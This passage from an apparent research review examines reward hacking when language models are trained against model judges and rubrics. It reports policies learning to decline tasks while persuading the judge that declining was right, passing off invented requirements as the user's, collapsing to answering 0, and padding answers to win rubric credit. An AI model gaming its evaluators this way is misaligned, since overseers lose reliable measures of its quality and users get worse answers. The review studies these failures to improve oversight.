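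Nobody has shown that essay policies lose topics in this way. Yue and Vance considered an open-ended task about refusing requests but trained no policies on it, because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories. Recalling facts also leaves little room for discovery. A model that has never learned a country's capital can't work it out by trying different answers, but it might find a new proof or a better essay structure that way.

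### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the starting model lacked. Most of the evidence comes from maths and code. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

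In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

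Lucky guesses can't easily explain this. Yue and colleagues found similar results for code, where passing every test by chance is very unlikely. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest maths problems. For 24 of 25 such grade-school problems that the starting model solved, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, in a check of only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model beat its starting model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if new methods have to come from outside the model.

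In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what it means. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems solved but can narrow the range of solutions the policy tries. In their runs on two hard benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

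Chen and colleagues then tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. A method built on this idea raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME competition, or three more of the 30 problems. On two other hard benchmarks, pass@256 stayed level or rose by 0.2 points.

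Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A solution that appears on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256, so some "unsolvable" problems were probably only very hard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. Raising each step to 90% brings that to 35%. Training may have improved only steps the model could already do, but the model now often solves a problem it almost always failed before.

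Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers went on to solve larger problems, using arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy on problems needing a new strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) may help reconcile these findings. In its experiments, reinforcement learning took models from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part examples.

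So for reasoning, training probably does more than select among outputs that were already likely to appear in a few hundred attempts. Essays pose a further difficulty because the labels limit how reliably the evaluator can recognise an improvement.

### Self-reward by majority vote

If a grader's knowledge adds so little on new questions, a policy might do nearly as well grading itself. Yue and Vance tested this without labels or a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 of the policy's answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

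Across six combinations of model and question collection, these policies scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The Qwen policies refused to answer for 9% of the former capitals they had known, and the Llama policies for 11%. Better-informed graders still helped somewhat. Policies graded by Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the self-graded ones, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 3.1 points higher.

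The method did worst for Qwen on TriviaQA, at 3.4 points below the answer key. The model was overconfident there, and answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. Two runs that required 27 agreeing samples matched the answer key, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions.

Yue and Vance counted the votes once and kept the key fixed. Many other methods recount the votes as the policy changes, which can fail badly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model on maths problems this way. At first it matched a model trained with the true answers, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

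The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose 40% of a policy's attempts give one wrong answer and no other answer is as common. The vote rewards the wrong answer, which makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. He and colleagues prove that if the leading answer stays the same and each update makes it more common, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. When they trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding its confidence instead of a vote, its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three. In simulations reported by *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), updates from different problems combined to cause the collapse, but models that started out confident never collapsed.

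The most extreme example comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 0 to every question. Its reasoning could still be sound, as when it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. Because all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward. Like a preference for long answers, always answering 0 can earn reward on any question, so the policy can apply it everywhere.

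Fixing the answer key before training prevents the policy from earning high reward by answering 0 to everything, because 0 would match almost none of the stored answers. But the key also preserves any mistakes the starting model made confidently. *JURY-RL* (2026) instead rewards a majority answer only when a formal proof checker confirms it. Neither remedy transfers easily to essays, which have no final answer to count or prove, and a policy that rated its own essays would be rewarded according to its own preferences.

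## Whether stronger judges or several judges help

For essays, the score usually has to come from another model. Developers can try to make that model harder to exploit by using a larger judge, having it reason before it scores, asking it to compare outputs instead of rating them one at a time, or combining several judges.

### Larger judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study by researchers at Meta and Yale, tested judges by training policies against them. The gold reward came from OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, which rated about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict those ratings.

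A non-reasoning judge gave its rating immediately. To get finer rewards than whole numbers, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If a judge put half its probability on 6 and half on 7, the reward was 6.5.

They trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b rated the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

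Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most eventually got the maximum rating of 9 from the training judge, while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With a larger judge, those gpt-oss-120b ratings generally peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models. But policies eventually hacked even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of them.

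### Judges that reason

To make reasoning judges, the researchers trained Qwen3 models to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each rating, as well as the rating itself. They then trained these judges further with GRPO. If gpt-oss-120b had given an output the rating s and the judge predicted ŝ, the judge's reward was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. An error of three points still earned 0.89, and an invalid rating earned −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning properly and give a valid rating. Before it, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

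Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters earned steadily higher ratings from gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold reward. The ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Reasoning judges appear to solve reward hacking if the gold reward is the only measure.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to decline the task and add text that persuaded the judge that declining was right, and it did so consistently.

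The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already told it to check for outputs designed to win a high rating and to treat them as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model built on the same Llama generation, scored 36.4%. On the harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

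Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, they may share weaknesses that other companies' models don't have. Arena-Hard's other default judge is Gemini 2.5, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more reproducible. The slow improvement before the jump may have been real, though the evidence for it comes from the same gold judge that the policy later exploited.

The study also varied the judge to find out why reasoning made such a difference. The agreement scores in the table compare each judge with gpt-oss-120b on 738 outputs, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

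| Judge | Agreement | Ratings of its policies by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning not imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
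| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics, one for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only about two points once the judge had been trained on the ratings. The policies still hacked this judge even when it had the rubrics.

Reasoning alone is also not enough to prevent a judge from being hacked. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, was hacked much like the non-reasoning judges. An untrained Qwen3-4B model that reasoned before rating soon gave its policies high rewards, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved little. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse after peaking, though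 less so than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The researchers conclude that a judge benefits from detailed training on how to evaluate, not just on the final ratings. That may be right, but the results could also have a less encouraging explanation. A judge that imitates the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, may inherit its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses in the small judge would then get high ratings from the gold judge too. Gold ratings would rise for exactly the policies trained against the judges that copied the gold judge most closely, which is roughly what happened.

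A judge seems to need training to reason well. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Asking an untrained Llama-3-8B to reason before judging lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 58.8%. After training, the reasoning judge reached 84.1%, against 83.9% for an ordinary reward model fitted to the same preference data. The reasoning judge's advantage was larger when both were built from Qwen2.5-7B, at 85.3% against 77.3%.

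Longer reasoning also makes training take more compute, because the judge has to evaluate every output the policy writes. The Meta and Yale researchers ran the reasoning judge on four machines with eight GPUs each, as much hardware as they used to train the policy.

### Comparing outputs in pairs

People often find it easier to choose between two essays than to rate one, and the same may be true of model judges. To turn comparisons into a reward for GRPO, the Meta and Yale researchers had the judge compare each output with the other seven in its group. The output's reward was the share of those seven that it beat.

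Rating eight outputs takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with ratings, so the researchers ran only a small experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and 8-billion-parameter judges.

The reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it severely. The policy trained against the reasoning judge kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, and on Arena-Hard it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3. But it had also learned to persuade the judge, partly by getting GPT-4.1 to treat requirements the policy had invented as the user's.

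Comparing two outputs can't remove a preference that the judge applies to both. If two essays are equally good, a noise-free judge that gives any extra credit for a friendly closing line will always choose the one that has it. The reward also doesn't measure the quality of the group as a whole. If the verdicts are consistent, the eight win rates always average 50%, even if every essay is poor. The researchers therefore tracked progress by comparing the policies with GPT-4o.

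A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, describe judges that reverse their choice when the two answers swap places, and judges that rate A above B separately but prefer B when they see both. To reduce these inconsistencies, the researchers trained a judge partly on whether its ratings and comparisons were consistent. The judge's agreement with human annotators rose from 69.6% to 76.8% on one test. A more consistent judge should give the policy a less noisy reward, but it could still consistently prefer friendly closing lines.

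### Accurate judges and useful judges

The Meta and Yale results suggest that choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test, as developers usually do, is risky. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than either long-reasoning judge did, but the gold ratings of policies trained against it fell, while those of policies trained against the long-reasoning judges rose. The two 8-billion-parameter judges with an agreement of 86.0 also produced policies of different quality.

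Other models wrote the test outputs before any policy had learned to exploit these judges. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of output that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 738 outputs has about a 7% chance of including at least one. In 1,200 training steps, a policy writes more than a million outputs, so it should produce that kind more than 100 times. Each time, the high reward makes it more common.

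*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of the policies trained against those models. The paper recommends test pairs in which the good and bad answers differ in correctness and as little else as possible, because otherwise a reward model can score well on the benchmark just by rewarding tidy formatting. It also recommends comparing many good and bad answers to each prompt and collecting the answers from various models.

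Kim and colleagues caution against choosing the benchmark that best predicts overoptimisation, because benchmarks with an extremely high correlation with it were worse at predicting some aspects of final performance. This may be because a reward model can resist hacking by giving the policy little to learn from. For example, a reward model that gave every output the same score could never be hacked, but it would be useless for training.

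A similarly titled paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found a weak positive relationship between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and equally accurate reward models led to different results. According to the researchers' slides, for a fixed budget, testing more responses per prompt is more informative than testing more prompts. This fits GRPO training, which compares only outputs for the same prompt.

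The most direct way to compare judges is to train a policy with each one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consider this the gold standard but too expensive to do routinely. They instead try to predict the outcome of training from how well each judge does on cheaper tasks, including predicting human preferences and recognizing correct answers to questions that can be checked.

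Even changing how a judge reports its verdict can affect accuracy and usefulness differently. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. The judges marked each output against a list of criteria, and gpt-oss-120b graded the finished policies.

In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion as met or not met, or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the 0-to-10 ratings produced a better policy in seven of eight tests. Yet they were less accurate than the yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy against three stronger models. (The comparison is inexact, because a rating could earn partial credit for being close while a yes-or-no verdict could not.)

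Zhang and colleagues attribute the better training results to fewer tied scores. If six of eight outputs score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Tied outputs get the same advantage, so training can't favour one over the other. The 0-to-10 ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings.

Asking the judge to mark all the criteria in one call had the opposite effect. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and the Qwen3-1.7B policy, the share of tied pairs on science questions rose from 26% to 64%. The share of groups in which every output got the same reward rose from 3% to 34%, and those groups contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The policy's score on held-out science questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

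But the share of ties doesn't reliably predict how useful a judge's verdicts are either. When gpt-oss-20b judged answers to medical questions without writing a critique, 69% of pairs were tied, compared with 35% when it wrote the critique first. The Qwen3-1.7B policies trained on these verdicts scored practically the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test. Breaking a tie helps only if the judge has a good reason to prefer one answer. A judge that gives two equally good essays 7 and 8 because one has headings introduces a bias toward headings.

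Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 tests, counting ties for first place. The advantage was clearest with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Most of the differences were small, and all the policies in these tests had under 2 billion parameters, but verdict-first also beat critique-first in three of four tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

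### Ways of combining scores

If judges have different weaknesses, an output that exploits one may score badly with another. The simplest way to use this is to average their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious rules. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

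reward = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between each judge's score and the mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A jury can also take a majority vote, for instance on whether an output deserves at least 7 out of 10.

Suppose three judges score four essays, and λ is 0.5.

| Essay | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty | Majority gives at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
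| Sound and ordinary | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Exploits one judge | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 | No |
| Excellent, but one judge misreads it | 9, 9, 4 | 7.3 | 4 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Exploits all three judges | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 | Yes |

Averaging the scores doesn't distinguish the ordinary essay from the one that exploits a single judge. The other rules do, but worst-case scoring and the disagreement penalty also lower the excellent essay's score. Judges probably disagree more about unusual essays, so these two rules may discourage some of the discoveries that make reinforcement learning attractive. A majority vote works well on these three essays, but as a reward it doesn't increase when an essay that already passes gets better. Every rule gives its best result to the essay that exploits all three judges.

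Averaging scores also requires the judges to use the scale in the same way. If one judge's scores range from 1 to 10 and another's from 6 to 8, the first judge will largely determine the ranking.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' set-up to test ensembles, which are sets of reward models that score together. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that the reduction was incomplete. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary of that work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles helped more when their members already differed before learning from preferences than when they differed only in that stage. Policies could still exploit faults that every member shared.

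An ensemble of large language models takes a lot of memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a less demanding way to estimate uncertainty, using a single reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes one reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar outputs. Policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained against the pessimistic model did better without one, even though they moved a long way from the starting policy.

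Recent tests with language-model judges have been less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on evaluators' judgments of its solutions, without an answer key. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. But late in training, the same thing happened as with one evaluator: the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell. The policy seems to have found strategies that earned high scores from all the evaluators. In Yue and Vance's experiment, combining judges into a jury likewise did not remove their shared doubts about the capitals of former states.

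### Why shared errors survive

The effect of shared errors on an average is easy to calculate. Suppose each judge's error on an output has two independent parts, a shared part c that is the same for every judge and an individual part u. For J judges, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is as good as

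J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab use this to describe a panel's effective size, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Effective size, 5 judges | Effective size, 20 judges | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges provide most of the possible benefit, and a hundred would still help less than two independent ones. Replacing a judge with one whose errors are less correlated with the others' can therefore help more than adding several similar judges. Judges from the same family, or fitted to the same preference labels, are unlikely to differ much.

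A majority vote helps less when the judges tend to make the same errors. If five judges each make the wrong decision 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab also calculated how much a panel can overrate the output it selects. Choosing the best of K outputs favours those that the panel overrates. If the errors have variance v and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, and if we set aside any generosity that applies equally to every output for a prompt, the average overstatement is at most

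√(2v × log K)

Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point and K is 1,000. The limit is 3.7 points for a single judge and 1.7 for the average of five independent judges. If the five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.9, and with a hundred such judges it is still 2.6.

If judges raise the score of every output for a prompt by the same amount, this doesn't affect which output wins or what GRPO reinforces, but a bonus they all give for a feature that only some outputs have affects both.

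The problem is probably worse under reinforcement learning than these numbers suggest. The bound applies to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors stay as well behaved as they were at the start. A policy breaks that condition once it learns to consistently produce outputs that the judges overrate. The correlation between judges' errors might be 0.2 on ordinary essays and nearly 1 on the essays the policy writes after 1,000 training steps.

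Disagreement between judges measures only their individual errors, not the ones they share. Suppose every judge adds half a point for a friendly closing line. Their scores would be the same if the line really made an essay half a point better, so no calculation using those scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this more generally. To find a shared error, a developer needs information from outside the panel, such as a check that doesn't depend on the judges' opinions or a person who reads the outputs.

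## Scoring against a written list of criteria

Because a rubric lists the weighted criteria for each prompt, anyone can read what the reward is supposed to be for.

### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, but covering thousands of training prompts by hand is expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write them instead. For each question, a model was given a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

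One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows a shortened version of their rubric, applied to an invented answer that gets the arithmetic right but recommends giving all 780 mEq in the first four hours.

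| Criterion | Weight | Points from a strict judge | Points from a lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
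| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is

points earned / total points available

where an answer earns the points for a negative criterion by avoiding the mistake. Here 23 points are available, so the strict judge gives 0.35 and the lenient one 0.57. The lenient judge accepts two criteria that the answer only half meets, and a dangerous answer ends up with more than half the marks.

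Even the strict judge gives points for correct arithmetic that leads to the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) focuses on how these points are added up. It describes one proposed remedy that links each criterion to its prerequisites, so that an answer can't earn points for a detail if it fails the requirement that makes the detail valuable.

Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, deciding for itself how to weigh the criteria.

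### Gains over a rating without criteria

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The single rating based on the whole rubric worked best. Compared with policies trained on a plain 1-to-10 rating, policies trained on this one showed relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

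A second experiment compared different sources of criteria, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

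Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The models wrote criteria about as useful as the experts' if they saw a good answer first. Rubrics helped weak judges most. When a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the reward, the rubric raised the policy's score by 4.7 points and brought it almost level with policies trained with larger judges.

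The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

These gains are large, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini marks as meeting a rubric would do well on that test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because those questions have an answer key, but it is much smaller.

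### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), another group at Scale AI that included Gunjal, tested how far a rising rubric score reflects better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with automatically generated rubrics. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

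A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same outputs against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

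| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel judged that about two-thirds of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was not in the answer. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher marks from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

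Requiring all three panel members to reject a credit makes the measure conservative, but the panel can still be wrong. In a separate comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. The exploitation rate could also rise simply because the policy has already made the easy real improvements, so that mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones.

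HealthBench scores suggest that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge did get worse. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text says a quarter). With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising throughout, so it could not be used to tell when to stop training. The self-internalisation gap, a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, could.

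Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sort them into three types. The examples here apply these types to the bicarbonate question.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | The answer shows the calculation but never notes the lower dose |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends 150 mEq without explaining why, and the judge fills in the reason |
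| Accepting a related point instead of the required one | 29.4% | The answer says bicarbonate can have side effects but doesn't mention the risk of correcting too fast |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Splitting criteria into single requirements should help with the first type, but the other two depend on how strictly the judge reads.

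### Leniency in long lists

The length of the list affects how strict a judge is. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges check 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges checked the rules one at a time and also all at once.

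In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Liao and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the full list that included it.

Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly on 65 to 79% of the rules, and nearly all the changes made them more lenient. The verdict on the whole list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57 rules.

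Some of that increase is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, 57 independent checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations, which is enough to create a conflict. But this doesn't explain why the judges were more lenient on individual rules. It is also unclear which verdict is right, since the rules have no official answers and a judge may interpret a rule better when it considers the others too.

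When judges had to give a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict, conflicts fell for three judges and rose for two. Training a judge to be consistent and rewriting the rules both helped.

Rubrics are usually much shorter than 57 rules; those in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data average 7.5 criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges mark medical criteria one at a time instead of all together, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. The effect is probably small for an ordinary rubric, but it could matter for a developer who tries to prevent reward hacking by adding a long list of prohibitions.

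### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the criteria leave something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

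The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the answers had changed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three judges gave the trained policy lower overall ratings, but the declines were smaller with the stronger training judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 0.95 in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 in the one with GPT-4o-mini. In science, the declines were 0.31 and 1.65.

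Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the criteria reward. They classified about 13,000 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Only 8.6% was for avoiding something undesirable, such as false statements. This imbalance is understandable, because someone who knows a subject can list what an answer should mention but not every way it could mislead.

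Such a rubric rewards longer answers. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the total, and also a 10% chance of containing an error. It gains 0.5 percentage points on average from that criterion. Correctness criteria make up 3.6% of the total weight in these rubrics. If all of that weight is in a single criterion that requires the answer to be free of errors, the sentence loses 0.36 points on average when the answer has no errors yet, and nothing when it already has one. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward either way, even though the reader has more to read and more chances of being misled.

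The policy changed much as this calculation suggests. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), with more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

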